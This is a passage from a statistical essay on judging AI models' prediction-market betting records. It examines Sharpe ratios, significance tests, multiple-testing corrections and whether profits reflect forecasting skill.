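| Llama 4 Scout | 0.805 | 24 | −0.1799 | 23 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash (Lite) | 0.855 | 23 | −0.1842 | 24 |

The ratios have no confidence intervals. If the 1,367 events were independent and each counted as one result, the standard error of each ratio would be about 0.027. The gap between first place and eleventh is 0.030, so the order of the top eleven could easily be luck.

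### Among losing strategies, more noise gives a better score

Suppose two bettors each lose 5% on average, one buying 50-cent contracts and the other buying 10-cent contracts. The first bettor's returns have a standard deviation of about 1 and a Sharpe ratio of −0.050, while the second's have a standard deviation of about 2.9 and a ratio of −0.017. The second bettor therefore ranks higher despite taking more risk for the same average loss.

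A strategy with a bigger loss can even rank higher. CFA Institute's *Refining the Sharpe Ratio* (2010) describes two funds, of which the one with the lower return and higher volatility had the better ratio. In Prophet Arena's table, Gemini 2.5 Pro lost 12.4% and ranks 3rd, while Claude Opus 4.1 lost 1.8% and ranks 14th. The Spaulding Group, which publishes a journal on measuring investment performance, wrote after a market crash that this problem had seldom mattered while rising markets kept long-term excess returns positive.

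Akeda, in *Another Interpretation of Negative Sharpe Ratio*, argues that the ratio is a valid measure of performance even when it is negative. One defence of this view is to compare the two strategies at equal risk. If the 10-cent bettor staked about a third as much and kept the rest in cash, the standard deviation would fall to 1 and the average loss to 1.7%, which is better than the other strategy's 5% loss at the same risk. That argument works for someone who has to take a given amount of risk, such as the manager of a stock fund, but a bettor can choose not to bet, which is better than either strategy.

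The t-statistic is the Sharpe ratio multiplied by √n, so a negative ratio closer to zero means weaker evidence that the strategy loses money. On this reading, a high place in Prophet Arena's table means that a model's losses were harder to distinguish from bad luck, not that the model performed better.

Three of Yang's co-authors, Anri Gu, Jibang Wu and Haifeng Xu, later took a different view of the ratio. In their 2026 paper, Gu and colleagues report a Sharpe ratio only for the live Kalshi pilot and say that one for their simulated bets "would be uninformative", because each event resolves independently and most models have negative returns. Independence is not a good reason, since a ratio per bet is well defined for independent bets and easier to analyse. The argument about negative returns is sound and applies fully to Prophet Arena's table, but it applies less to Gu and colleagues' own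 simulations, in which ten of 18 models made a profit when stakes were proportional to the gap between forecast and price.

### The two tables don't match

An average return and a Sharpe ratio together imply a standard deviation. Gemini 2.5 Pro's average loss of 0.124 and ratio of −0.0230 imply 0.124/0.0230, or about 5.4. The confidence interval for the average return implies a standard deviation too, because its half-width is about 1.96 standard errors. With a half-width of 0.050 and 1,367 events, it is

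$$\frac{0.050 \times \sqrt{1{,}367}}{1.96} \approx 0.94.$$

If Yang and colleagues resampled the 72,136 markets instead of the events, the same interval would imply 6.9, which is much closer to 5.4. But that doesn't work for other models.

| Forecaster | Implied by Sharpe ratio | Implied by interval, resampling events | Implied by interval, resampling markets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5.4 | 0.94 | 6.9 |
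| o3 | 3.1 | 2.1 | 14.9 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 1.1 | 0.75 | 5.5 |
| GPT-4o | 0.78 | 2.0 | 14.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.24 | 1.8 | 12.7 |

Differences in the number of forecasts can't explain the mismatch either. The two figures would agree if Gemini 2.5 Pro's record contained about 45,000 independent results and GPT-4o's only about 220. But the intervals for their Brier scores are equally wide, which suggests that the samples are similar in size. Claude Opus 4.1 probably forecast fewer events, perhaps 150 judging by its Brier interval. That would reduce the figure implied by its return interval to about 0.6, which is still more than twice 0.24.

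Different weights are a more likely explanation. Yang and colleagues define the average return over markets but describe the Sharpe ratio as using the mean and variance over events. If the ratios weight every event equally, their numerators are not the published average returns. To reproduce the ratios with the event-level standard deviations implied by the intervals, Gemini 2.5 Pro would need an event-weighted return of 0.978 instead of 0.876, and GPT-4o would need 0.925 instead of 0.970. Changes that large are possible. In the Polymarket data of Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe, switching from market to event weights moved the return on cheap contracts by more than 10 percentage points.

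The two tables may also cover different periods. At least one other analysis in the same paper uses only forecasts made by 10 September 2025, a month before the main cutoff.

The arithmetic shows only that the tables can't describe the same returns with the same weights. But a change of weights or sample could have produced much of Gemini 2.5 Pro's rise from 17th to 3rd and Claude Opus 4.1's fall from 1st to 14th, so we can't attribute either change to the adjustment for risk.

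### A flawless record at 97 cents

A bettor can get a very high Sharpe ratio without any skill by buying near-certain outcomes. Suppose someone places 25 bets on 96-cent contracts and 25 on 98-cent contracts, and each contract is worth a cent less than it costs. The expected loss is about 1% per bet. But there is a 13% chance that all 50 bets win. Each bet then gains 2% or 4%, the average gain is 3.1%, and the Sharpe ratio is about 2.9 per bet. A skilled bettor who wins 55% of the time at 50 cents has a ratio of 0.10 per bet.

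If one of the 98-cent contracts had lost, the ratio would have been 0.07, and a second loss would have made it negative. The correction for skewness can't reveal this risk beforehand, because it uses the skewness of the observed returns, and this record, with no losses, has none. If all the contracts had cost 97 cents, the standard deviation would have been zero and the ratio infinite.

Hedge funds have produced similar records by selling insurance against market crashes. Goetzmann and colleagues retell a *Wall Street Journal* account of Integral Investment Management, a Dallas fund that boasted of "the highest Sharpe ratio in the industry" in 1998. Its manager promised gains of 1% to 2% a month in flat or rising markets, with losses only if certain stocks fell by more than 30%. The Art Institute of Chicago lost nearly $43 million in the fund.

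In a fairly priced prediction market, this approach can raise the observed ratio but not the true one. Goetzmann and colleagues derived the highest true Sharpe ratio that anyone can reach by combining claims on all the possible outcomes. If outcome $i$ has price $q_i$ and true probability $p_i^*$, and we ignore interest, it is given by

$$S_{\max}^2 = \sum_i \frac{q_i^2}{p_i^*} - 1.$$

When every price equals the true probability, the sum is 1 and the highest possible ratio is zero. For a single yes-or-no market, the formula reduces to the square of the ratio for one bet, so combining Yes and No contracts doesn't raise the ratio. But when prices are wrong, a bettor can have a positive true ratio without making forecasts. If favourites are slightly too cheap, as Bürgi and colleagues found on Kalshi, a bettor can achieve this by buying all of them, at least before costs.

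The record can also be misleading if a bettor changes stakes. Goetzmann and colleagues found that a manager trying to maximise the Sharpe ratio should take more risk after poor results. By the same logic, a bettor with a lucky start can protect a high ratio by betting less afterwards.

### Testing the difference between two ratios

A confidence interval for the difference between two strategies' Sharpe ratios improves the comparison. An older test, by Jobson and Korkie, assumes normally distributed returns. In *Robust performance hypothesis testing with the Sharpe ratio*, Ledoit and Wolf (2008) show that this test is invalid when extreme returns are more common than a normal distribution implies. They propose computing the interval with a symmetric version of the bootstrap-t. Each resample keeps the two strategies' returns from the same period together and, if returns depend on earlier ones,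 consists of blocks of consecutive periods. If the interval excludes zero, the analyst concludes that the ratios differ. For betting records, the analyst could resample whole events instead of periods.

Ledoit and Wolf's test often can't detect real differences between Sharpe ratios. Its power is low when the record is short, the true difference is small or the two strategies' returns are only weakly correlated. O'Connor criticises Ledoit and Wolf for not discussing the test's power. In one of their examples, which compares two hedge funds over ten years, O'Connor calculated a correlation of 0.00 between the funds' returns.

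Correlation matters because shared luck cancels when we compare two strategies. For small ratios and roughly normal returns, the standard error of the difference is about

$$\sqrt{\frac{2(1-\rho)}{n}},$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation between the strategies' returns. In Prophet Arena, o3's ratio is 0.051 higher than that of Llama 4 Maverick, which ranks 12th. With 1,367 independent events, this gap is 1.3 standard errors if the returns are uncorrelated and 3.0 if the correlation is 0.8. Two models have a correlation of 0.8 if, for example, they buy the same contract in 90% of markets priced at 50 cents. The published ratios alone therefore can't tell us whether o3 was better.

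### Adjusting negative ratios

*A refinement to the Sharpe ratio and information ratio* (Israelsen, 2005) changes the denominator to correct rankings when excess returns are negative. The correction CFA Institute describes raises the standard deviation to the power of the excess return divided by its absolute value. That power is 1 when the excess return is positive, which leaves the ratio unchanged, and −1 when it is negative, so the excess return is multiplied by the standard deviation instead of divided by it. The bettor who loses 5% on 50-cent contracts then scores −0.05, and the one who loses 5% on 10-cent contracts scores about −0.15.

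The adjusted score puts Claude Opus 4.1 ahead of Gemini 2.5 Pro, whichever of the implied standard deviations we use. But it can favour a larger loss. A 5% loss with a standard deviation of 1 scores −0.05, which is better than the −0.06 for a 2% loss with a standard deviation of 3. It also depends on stake size, because halving every stake shrinks a negative score to a quarter of its size. A negative score no longer has a simple relation to the t-statistic, so it doesn't measure evidence. For Prophet Arena, the average return with its confidence interval is easier to interpret.

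### Measures that penalise large losses

Goetzmann, Ingersoll and colleagues (2007), in *Portfolio Performance Manipulation and Manipulation-proof Performance Measures*, show that managers can game many popular measures, even when trading is expensive, and describe one that they can't. It works like the average satisfaction of an investor who dislikes risk. Maillard (2017), in *Manipulation-Proof Performance Measure and the Cost of Tail Risk*, gives the formula. Applied to bets, with no interest on cash, it is

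$$\Theta = \frac{1}{1-A}\,\ln\!\left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} W_i^{\,1-A}\right).$$

Here $W_i$ is the bettor's bankroll after bet $i$ divided by the bankroll before it, and $A$ is the bettor's risk aversion, usually 2 or 3. The result is the guaranteed growth per bet that the bettor would consider as good as the strategy's uncertain returns.

The measure can't use the return on each dollar staked, because a losing bet would make $W_i$ zero and the score minus infinity. The analyst has to assume a bankroll and a stake. If $A$ is 3 and each bet uses 3% of the bankroll, the flawless record at around 97 cents scores 0.09% per bet. The skilled bettor, who wins 55% of the time at 50 cents, scores 0.17% and now ranks higher.

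Even so, the flawless record gets a positive score, although the strategy's true score is about −0.04%, because no formula that uses only past returns can penalise a loss that hasn't happened yet. The penalty for skewed returns can also be small when stakes are small. In Maillard's simulations, it was minor at low volatility and grew substantially as volatility or risk aversion increased.

The Sortino ratio deals with the complaint that the Sharpe ratio penalises large gains. It divides the average gain by the downside deviation, which is the square root of the average squared shortfall below a target. The Omega ratio divides total gains above a target by total shortfalls below it. With flat stakes and break-even as the target, every losing bet has the same shortfall of one dollar. If $g$ is the average net return and $w$ is the share of bets won, the two measures become

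$$\text{Sortino} = \frac{g}{\sqrt{1-w}}, \qquad \text{Omega} = 1 + \frac{g}{1-w}.$$

So under flat stakes, they depend only on the average return and the win rate. Both also share the main faults of the Sharpe ratio. If two bettors each lose 5%, the one who buys 10-cent contracts still scores better than the one who buys 50-cent contracts. If a record has no losses, both denominators are zero.

Ledoit and Wolf cite evidence that other performance measures can rank funds almost the same way as the Sharpe ratio, so the choice of measure may hardly matter for ordinary funds. That finding may not carry over to bets, because their payoffs are much more skewed than those of most funds.

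Maximum drawdown is the largest fall in an account from a peak to a later low. In the live Kalshi pilot it was $31.47, or 15.7% of the starting capital. Drawdown shows how much money a bettor needs to survive a bad run, which none of the ratios show. But it depends on the order of the results and tends to grow with the length of the record. For one-dollar fair bets at 50 cents, the expected maximum drawdown is about $12 over 100 bets and $125 over 10,000. Drawdown is also zero for any record without a losing bet.

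An evaluator can use market prices to account for losses that haven't happened yet. A fair bet at 97 cents has a standard deviation of about 0.18. Replacing the observed standard deviation with this figure reduces the flawless record's Sharpe ratio from 2.9 to 0.18, and its t-statistic over 50 bets from about 20 to 1.2. The method assumes that prices roughly reflect the risk, so it would make a real edge on favourites look slightly less certain than it is. But it needs only the prices paid, which any betting record should include.

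## How can a profit be told from luck?

A profit is evidence of skill only if luck alone would rarely have produced one as large. An analyst can measure how rarely by assuming that every market price was the true probability, so that $p^*=q$ and no bettor had an edge. An assumption like this, made so that it can be tested, is called a null hypothesis. If a profit as large as the observed one would be rare under this hypothesis, then either the bettor was unusually lucky or some prices were wrong and the bettor exploited them.

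### Redrawing the outcomes from the prices

If the prices are the true probabilities, a computer can simulate the luck directly.

1. Keep the bets exactly as the bettor made them, with the same contracts, prices and stakes.
2. Draw a new outcome for every market. A market priced at 20 cents resolves Yes in 20% of draws.
3. Work out the profit that the bets would have made with the new outcomes.
4. Repeat 10,000 times or more.
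5. Find the share of simulated profits that are at least as large as the actual one. This share is the p-value.

Unlike the bootstrap, this simulation includes wins and losses that didn't occur.

The five invented bets have only 32 combinations of wins and losses, so we can find the p-value by hand. The bettor collected $6.25 on $5 of bets. If the 20-cent contract wins, any other win brings the total to at least $6.25. The probability that the 20-cent contract and at least one other win is 0.20 × 0.978 = 0.196. If the 20-cent contract loses, the other four must all win, and the probability of that combination is 0.80 × 0.102 = 0.082. The p-value is the sum, 0.28, so more than a quarter of bettors with no edge would do at least this well.

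A t-test on the returns can give a very different answer. The table shows one-sided p-values for three records.

| Record | Average return | p-value from t-test | p-value from prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five invented bets | 1.25 | 0.40 | 0.28 |
| 100 bets at 5 cents, 10 wins | 2.00 | 0.05 | 0.03 |
| 25 bets at 96 cents and 25 at 98 cents, all won | 1.03 | Almost 0 | 0.22 |

The t-test estimates the noise from the results, while the simulation takes it from the prices. Ten wins at 5 cents are twice as many as expected. The extra wins inflate the measured standard deviation, so the t-test understates the evidence. In the flawless record, the t-test badly overstates the evidence because the results contain no losses. When contracts cost around 50 cents and the record is long, the two tests give nearly the same result.

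### Markets that depend on each other

The simulated outcomes have to be possible together. If three candidates in an election are priced at 50, 30 and 20 cents, the computer should draw one winner rather than draw each candidate's result separately. For a bet of a dollar on Yes for the first candidate and a dollar on No for the second, the payout has a standard deviation of $1.51. Separate draws would give $1.20, which makes a profit look too significant. If both dollars are instead bet on Yes, one for each of these candidates, the standard deviation is $1.15, but separate draws would give $1.83 and make a profit look less significant than it is. When the prices add up to more than a dollar, the analyst first scales them down to total one dollar.

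Some questions have several deadlines. *Whether Is Not When* (Fan, Sun and Zhao, 2026) gives the Polymarket prices one week before the US strike on Iran of 28 February 2026. A Yes share cost 20 cents for a strike by 28 February, 63 cents for one by 31 March and 75 cents for one by 31 December. A strike by one deadline is also a strike by every later one, so the computer can draw a single random number between 0 and 1 and count every market priced above that number, in dollars, as a Yes. A draw of 0.5 means a strike by 31 March but not by 28 February.

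If a forecaster bets on the same question several times at different prices, no single probability makes all the bets fair. The simplest solution is to test only the first bet on each question.

The analyst can't tell from prices how strongly separate events depend on the same news, so they have to make an assumption, which can greatly affect the results. In *Beyond Profit Rankings*, Jia and Sun (2026) simulated traders on Polymarket and tried to pick out the skilled ones. When their test correctly modelled the links between events, on average 0.4% to 0.6% of the traders it picked out were not skilled. When it ignored the links, the figure was between 12.5% and 39.4%, depending on the setting.

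### Better than the price, or profitable after costs?

A forecaster can beat the market's prices without making a profit after costs, so the two need separate tests. *Efficient Spread Betting Markets* (Vandenbruaene, De Ceuster and Annaert, 2022) reviews research on point-spread bets, where a bet on the favourite wins only if the favourite wins by more than a stated margin, and each side wins about half the time. The paper compares each strategy's win rate with 50%, to see whether it beats random picks, and with 52.4%, the break-even rate at odds of −110.

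The simulation can also test separately whether a bettor can beat the price and whether the strategy is profitable after fees. Suppose a bettor buys one contract at 50 cents in each of 1,000 independent markets and wins 540 times. After Kalshi's standard fee, the profit is $22.50. If the true probabilities are 50%, the chance of at least 540 wins is 0.6%, so the result is good evidence that the bettor can beat the price. To test for a profit after fees, the analyst instead draws the outcomes with the break-even probability of 51.75%. The chance of at least 540 wins is then 8%, so the evidence that the strategy is profitable after fees is much weaker.

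When a market has a bid-ask spread, the midpoint is a reasonable estimate of the market's probability. For the inflation market, where the bid is 28 cents and the offer is 32, the analyst would draw Yes 30% of the time but calculate profits from the price the bettor paid.

### Regression tests

A regression can test whether the forecasts add information to the prices. With $y$ equal to 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, the analyst fits

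$$y - q = b\,(p-q) + \text{error}.$$

If $b$ is 0, the forecaster's disagreements with the market contain no information. If it is 1, they are the right size on average, and if it is 0.5, they point in the right direction but are twice as large as they should be. The least-squares estimate is

$$\hat{b} = \frac{\sum (p-q)(y-q)}{\sum (p-q)^2}.$$

The numerator is the profit, before costs, from buying $p-q$ Yes contracts in each market, or selling them when $p-q$ is negative. The regression therefore also tests for profit, but for someone who bets more when the disagreement is larger.

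For the five invented bets, $\hat{b}$ is −1.5, with a standard error of 1.6 if the prices are right. Five bets are too few to prove anything, but the estimate has the opposite sign from the 25% gain under flat stakes. Most of that gain came from one low-priced contract on which the forecaster disagreed with the market by only 10 points.

Economists also test the prices themselves by fitting $y = a + cq$ and checking whether $a$ is 0 and $c$ is 1. If favourites are too cheap, as in the favourite-longshot bias, a bettor with no forecasting skill can buy them for long enough that the results justify rejecting the hypothesis of fair prices. Adding $b(p-q)$ to the regression tests whether the forecasts contain information beyond that bias. The equivalent in the simulation is to draw outcomes from probabilities corrected for the bias, such as 3% for a 5-cent contract.

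### Wealth as evidence

These tests assume that the analyst decided in advance how many bets to include. Someone who checks a worthless strategy repeatedly and stops at the first good result will find a significant result far too often. With a two-sided 5% test after each of ten equal batches of bets, the chance of at least one significant result is about 19%. With 100 batches it is about 37%, and with unlimited checking it approaches 100%.

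Shafer (2019), in *The Language of Betting as a Strategy for Statistical and Scientific Communication*, proposes using the factor by which a bettor has multiplied the money at risk as a measure of evidence. The bettor starts with one dollar, bets at the market's prices and never risks more than the current bankroll. If the prices are fair, the chance that the bankroll ever reaches 20 dollars is at most 1 in 20, by Ville's inequality.

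Suppose a bettor starts with one dollar, can't go into debt, and stops on reaching 20 dollars. Fair bets can't raise the expected bankroll above one dollar under any stopping rule. Because the bankroll is never negative, its expected value is at least 20 dollars times the probability of reaching 20 dollars, so that probability is at most 1/20.

The ban on borrowing is essential because a bettor with unlimited credit could double the stake after every loss on 50-cent contracts and be almost certain to reach any target. *Testing by Betting while Borrowing and Bargaining* (2024) studies which rejection rules still work if the bettor can borrow.

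Flat-stake records don't directly give this measure, but an analyst can calculate it from the forecasts and prices, for example by imagining a bettor who puts a share $p$ of the bankroll on Yes and the rest on No. Each market then multiplies the bankroll by $p/q$ if the event happens and by $(1-p)/(1-q)$ if it doesn't. Each factor is a likelihood ratio, the outcome's probability under the forecast divided by its probability under the price. Toronto's win would have multiplied o3-mini's bankroll by 2.73, and a loss would have multiplied it by 0.79. The five invented bets made a profit under flat stakes, but staked this way they turn one dollar into 49 cents.

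The analyst can check this bankroll after every bet, and can decide to collect more data because the results look promising. The analyst must fix each bet before its outcome is known, but needn't plan the whole series in advance. In Shafer's example, a sceptic bets against a weather forecaster every day, choosing each bet as the forecasts arrive. If the sceptic turned one dollar into a thousand after a year or two, that would be convincing evidence against the forecaster.

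When related markets cover a set of candidates, the factor is the winner's forecast probability divided by the winner's price. If several open bets might depend on the same news, the bettor can divide the bankroll among them, which multiplies it by the average of their factors. The 1-in-20 limit then holds however closely the outcomes are linked. It also holds with fees, because they only reduce the bankroll.

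This freedom somewhat reduces statistical power. For the earlier bettor, who wins 55% of the time on 50-cent contracts and forecasts exactly 55%, an ordinary one-sided test of 617 bets has an 80% chance of detecting the edge. The bankroll has about a 65% chance of reaching 20 dollars within 617 bets, and it takes nearly 900 bets for that chance to reach 80%. But about half of such bettors reach 20 dollars within 470 bets and can stop there.

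A shrinking bankroll can also hide a real edge if the forecasts are too high. If the same bettor forecast 65% each time, flat stakes would still earn 10% on average, but stakes sized by the forecasts would be too large, and the bankroll would tend to shrink.

### The best of many strategies

Prophet Arena's table has 24 entries. If 24 independent strategies have no edge and each takes a 5% test, the chance that at least one passes is

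$$1 - 0.95^{24} = 0.71.$$

When several models are tested, the chance that at least one appears profitable by luck is lower if they often buy the same contracts, because they tend to be lucky together. The problem can be worse for someone tuning a single model's betting rule. Five thresholds for abstaining, four subjects and three price ranges make 60 rules. If these were independent and each had a 5% chance of a false success, the chance of at least one would be 95%.

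The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% by the number of tests. With 24 strategies, each has to pass at the 0.21% level, which requires a gain of about 2.9 standard errors in a one-sided test. A test based on wealth can make a similar adjustment by dividing the starting dollar among the 24 strategies and requiring the total to reach 20 dollars. If 23 of them lose everything, the last one has to multiply its share by 480.

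The Bonferroni correction is stricter than necessary when strategies overlap. The economist Halbert White's Reality Check, published in 2000, accounts for the overlap with a bootstrap. The analyst calculates every strategy's average gain over a benchmark and records the largest. The analyst then resamples the events many times, keeping every strategy's bets on the events drawn. In each resample, the analyst subtracts each strategy's actual average gain from its resampled average, which removes any edge, and records the largest difference. The p-value is the share of resamples in which this difference is at least as large as the largest actual gain.

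The simulation from prices works the same way. The computer draws one set of outcomes, applies it to all 24 strategies, records the best result, and repeats. If all the strategies made identical bets, their results would be identical too, and there would be no penalty for testing several. Dividing each gain by its standard error before picking the best helps, because otherwise the long-shot strategies will usually have the largest gain.

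David Bailey and Marcos López de Prado proposed the deflated Sharpe ratio in 2014. It compares the best observed ratio with the highest one that luck would be expected to produce among $N$ independent strategies, which is approximately

$$S_0 = \sqrt{V}\left[0.423\,\Phi^{-1}\!\left(1-\frac{1}{N}\right) + 0.577\,\Phi^{-1}\!\left(1-\frac{1}{eN}\right)\right].$$

$V$ is the variance of the ratios across strategies, $e$ is about 2.718, and $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a probability into a number of standard errors. For 24 strategies the bracket is 1.98, so the best of 24 worthless strategies will typically be about two standard errors above break-even. The deflated ratio is then

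$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{S-S_0}{\mathrm{SE}(S)}\right),$$

where the standard error includes the correction for skewed returns. Despite its name, it is a probability, and analysts usually want it to be above 0.95.

Suppose that the best of 24 strategies won 550 of 1,000 bets at 50 cents. Its Sharpe ratio is 0.10, and if the strategies' ratios differ only through luck, $S_0$ is 0.063. The deflated ratio is 0.88, which fails the test. The test seems too strict here, because the chance that the best of 24 independent bettors with no edge wins at least 550 times is only 2%. The deflated ratio is stricter because it uses the sampling error of a single record around $S_0$, and the best of many lucky records varies less than a single record does.

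These corrections all depend on an honest count of the strategies the researcher tried. When strategies overlap, analysts group those with similar returns to estimate the effective number of independent ones. But nobody outside a project can count the strategies its researchers tried and dropped.

### Fresh data and a higher hurdle

A researcher can choose a betting rule using one set of events, write it down, and test it once on later events that played no part in the choice. An ordinary 5% test is then valid however many rules the researcher tried earlier, so there is no need to count them. Splitting the events this way leaves a smaller sample for each stage, and the later events can no longer serve as a final test once the researcher uses them to revise the rule.

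Many sports betting rules have failed on new data. Vandenbruaene and colleagues describe a study in which home underdogs in playoff games beat the point spread more than 70% of the time. When other researchers examined a large sample of basketball games and later American football games, home teams in playoffs did no better than chance. Betting on home underdogs in regular football games was significantly profitable from 1973 to 1987, but in more recent periods these bets won less than half the time.

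Their review covers 628 tests of simple betting strategies in 46 papers, none of which corrected for the number of tests.

| Result | Share of the 628 tests |
|---|---|
| Profitable in its own sample | More than 50% |
| Significantly different from random picks, ordinary 5% test | 18% |
| Significantly different from random picks, hurdle of 3 | 3% |
| Significantly profitable after costs, ordinary 5% test | 7% |
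| Significantly profitable after costs, hurdle of 3 | 0% |

A result clears the hurdle of 3 if it lies more than three standard errors from the benchmark ($|z|>3$). A Bonferroni correction for all 628 tests would require 3.95, but many of these tests apply the same strategy to overlapping data. Vandenbruaene and colleagues therefore selected 85 tests with little overlap and applied three different corrections, all of which gave hurdles of at least 3. Even with only 20 tests, the Bonferroni hurdle would be slightly above 3.

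They also found that the strategies tested on the largest samples were unprofitable and profits were more common in small samples. Luck would produce this pattern, especially if journals prefer significant results. Three papers supplied 40% of the significant profits under the ordinary test.

A hurdle of three standard errors is sensible for a rule found by searching through old results, but it would be needlessly strict for a single rule fixed in advance. A strategy that gains an average of 5% on 50-cent contracts needs 3,600 bets for its expected gain to reach three standard errors, compared with about 1,540 for the usual 1.96.

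### Bold forecasts that share one guess

When events are correlated, a reckless forecaster can top a ranking. Paleka and colleagues illustrate this with a hidden fair coin that sets the bias of a long series of other coins. If the hidden coin lands heads, each of the others has a 2/3 chance of heads, and if it lands tails, each has a 1/3 chance. One forecaster always says 2/3, a second always says 1/3, and a third gives the correct overall probability, 1/2. Over enough flips, one of the first two will almost certainly have the best score, and the forecaster who says 1/2 will come second.

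The same thing happens with profits. Suppose 1,000 contracts cost 50 cents each and depend on the hidden coin in this way. Each price is right given what anyone could know beforehand, so a bettor who buys Yes on all of them has no edge. But half the time the bettor will finish with an average return of about 1.33, which a test that treats the bets as independent would put 11 standard errors above break-even.

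*Diversity, Efficiency, and Incentives in Political Prediction Markets* (2026) examines whether traders in Republican areas, who earned more on markets for the 2024 US election, were better forecasters or had simply bought more Trump contracts. If they were better forecasters, areas with a long Republican history should have done well. But among areas with the same 2024 vote, those that had been more Republican in 2020 earned less. Profits rose with the local shift towards Trump, which suggests that they came from holding the winning contract.

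Correcting for the number of strategies can't solve this problem, because the record contains only one independent result. Paleka and colleagues recommend testing forecasters over several separate periods, with new forecasting dates as well as new questions, so that one election can't influence every test. They also say it is unclear whether current language models bet so consistently on one outcome.

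### Do winning traders keep winning?

If past profits reflect skill, the same traders should keep making them. Researchers can check this on Polymarket because it records every trade on a public blockchain. Roberto Gómez-Cram, Yunhan Guo and colleagues studied 1.72 million accounts from 2023 to 2025, using a test described in Nechepurenko's *Per-Market Information Leakage and Order-Flow Skill* (2026). They created 10,000 random versions of each account's record by switching buys and sells, each time switching either all the trades on an event or none. An account counted as skilled if fewer than 5% of the random versions did as well. About 3% of accounts qualified, and 44% of those qualified again on a separate set of events, compared with roughly 10% in similar studies of mutual funds.

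Large profits were a poor guide to skill. The Jerusalem Post reports that only 12% of the biggest winners passed the test. About 60% of the accounts that the researchers classed as lucky winners lost money on the separate events.

The 44% figure is less convincing than it looks, because switching directions works well only when possible gains and losses are about the same size. Suppose someone with no edge buys fairly priced 97-cent contracts on 20 separate events. The chance that all 20 win is 54%. If they do, switching a bet turns its 3-cent gain into a 3-cent loss, so only about one in a million random versions would match the actual profit, and the account would count as skilled. It would have a 54% chance of passing again on another 20 events. Some of the accounts that qualified twice may therefore be buyers of favourites who haven't yet had a loss. Simulating outcomes using the prices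 as probabilities would avoid this error.

Fan and colleagues used a similar test on Polymarket questions about geopolitical conflicts. They split each account's profit into a part from betting on whether an event would happen and a part from betting on when. For the first part, 5.0% of 71,133 accounts passed at the 5% significance level, the share luck would produce. For timing, 7.8% of 13,241 accounts passed. Timing profits also persisted to some extent. Of the accounts selected for their timing profits on the earlier half of the questions, 22.5% had significant timing profits on the later half, compared with 9.0% of other accounts.

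Other evidence of persistence is weaker. Jia and Sun followed 1,101 accounts selected partly for past profits. An account that made money one week had 2.63 times the odds of making money the next. Knowing the previous week's result reduced the Brier score for predicting a profit from 0.249 to 0.231. But when cases with no profit or loss in the previous week were excluded, the score fell only from 0.248 to 0.246. Much of the apparent persistence may therefore come from inactive accounts, which count as unprofitable week after week.

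Akey, Grégoire and colleagues (2026), in *Who Wins and Who Loses in Prediction Markets?*, found modest persistence in traders' monthly performance on Polymarket, but warned that it may reflect which traders remain in the sample. Traders who lose early may stop trading and so drop out of the later months.

Even a persistent profit need not come from forecasting. Akey and colleagues found that successful traders tend to post offers and wait, while unsuccessful ones accept other people's prices. In Fan and colleagues' study, the most active accounts with significant timing profits posted the order in 62% of their trading volume, compared with 36% for other accounts. Traders who post orders avoid paying the spread and may earn it, so they can make money with forecasts no better than the market's.

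## How do accuracy and stake size turn into profit?

A bettor can make money with forecasts that are less accurate than the market's, even after paying the spread, as long as the errors are of the right kind. A forecaster who is more accurate than the market can still lose money by betting the wrong amounts.

### Profit without better accuracy

In the earlier example from Yang and colleagues, the price was 50 cents and the true probability was 60%. A forecast of 45% had a better expected Brier score than one of 90%, but it lost money because it was below the price while the true probability was above it.

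Two forecasters can each profit from the other, depending on who sets the price. Suppose the true probability is 50%, and one forecaster estimates 60% while the other estimates 40%. If the first sets the price at 60 cents, the second buys No for 40 cents and gains 10 cents on average. If the second sets the price at 40 cents, the first buys Yes and also gains 10 cents on average. Wunderlich and Memmert (2020), in *Are betting returns a useful measure of accuracy in (sports) forecasting?*, constructed a similar example, which they called the profitability paradox. It can arise because the bookmaker has to set odds on every outcome, and the bettor only needs to find odds that are too generous, which doesn't require an accurate estimate of the probability.

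Wunderlich (2022), in *Sports forecasting*, reports a simulation that controlled the size of the bookmaker's errors, the size of the bettor's errors and the correlation between the two. Almost all bettors who were exactly as accurate as the bookmaker made money. Their returns fell as the two sets of errors became more correlated, and rose as both sides became less accurate.

A short calculation explains this pattern. Let the market's errors have standard deviation $\sigma_m$, the forecaster's $\sigma_f$, and let $\rho$ be their correlation. The forecaster buys one contract on whichever side the forecast favours, gaining the size of the market's error when that side is right and losing it otherwise. If the errors are normal and average zero, the expected profit per contract is

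$$\sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi}}\;\frac{\sigma_m^2-\rho\,\sigma_m\sigma_f}{\sqrt{\sigma_m^2+\sigma_f^2-2\rho\,\sigma_m\sigma_f}}.$$

When the forecaster and the market both have typical errors of 5 percentage points, the profit is 2.8 cents if their errors are uncorrelated, 2.0 cents if the correlation is 0.5 and 0.9 cents if it is 0.9. The profit is positive whenever the correlation $\rho$ is below $\sigma_m/\sigma_f$, the ratio of the market's typical error to the forecaster's. So a forecaster with errors twice as large as the market's can make money before costs if the correlation is under 0.5.

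Someone who copies the price and adds random noise is exactly on that boundary and earns nothing. A forecast is profitable exactly when mixing a little of it into the price would make the price more accurate. So a profitable forecaster needs information the price doesn't reflect, but needn't be more accurate than the market.

Hubáček and Šír (2020), in *Beating the market with a bad predictive model*, propose training a model to make errors unrelated to the market's, instead of training it only to be accurate. They prove that a model with worse price estimates can then make systematic profits. Most of their calculations leave out the spread, so a real bettor would need a larger advantage. Their advice is relevant to Prophet Arena because showing the models the market price probably makes their errors more correlated with the market's.

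In Wunderlich and Memmert's simulation, a more accurate bettor still earned more when everything else stayed the same. But their analysis of real odds from tennis, soccer and American football gives another reason not to infer accuracy from profit. They placed bets at random and counted how often the return reached a given level. In women's tennis, random bettors reached 10% over 100 bets, or 15% over 50, often enough that luck could not be ruled out at the 5% level. The risk of mistaking luck for accuracy differed between sports, and Wunderlich suggests that it depends on the bookmaker's margin and on how many long shots the data contain.

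### Better accuracy without profit

Suppose a forecaster bets on 20 markets, all priced at 50 cents. In 19 of them, the forecast is slightly on the wrong side of the price, and in the last, the forecaster has spotted a large mispricing. The table compares betting one dollar on each market with buying $2(p-q)$ contracts, which makes the bet grow with the gap between the forecast and the price.

| | Each of 19 markets | The other market | All 20 markets |
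|---|---|---|---|
| True probability | 0.48 | 0.70 | |
| Forecast | 0.51 | 0.70 | |
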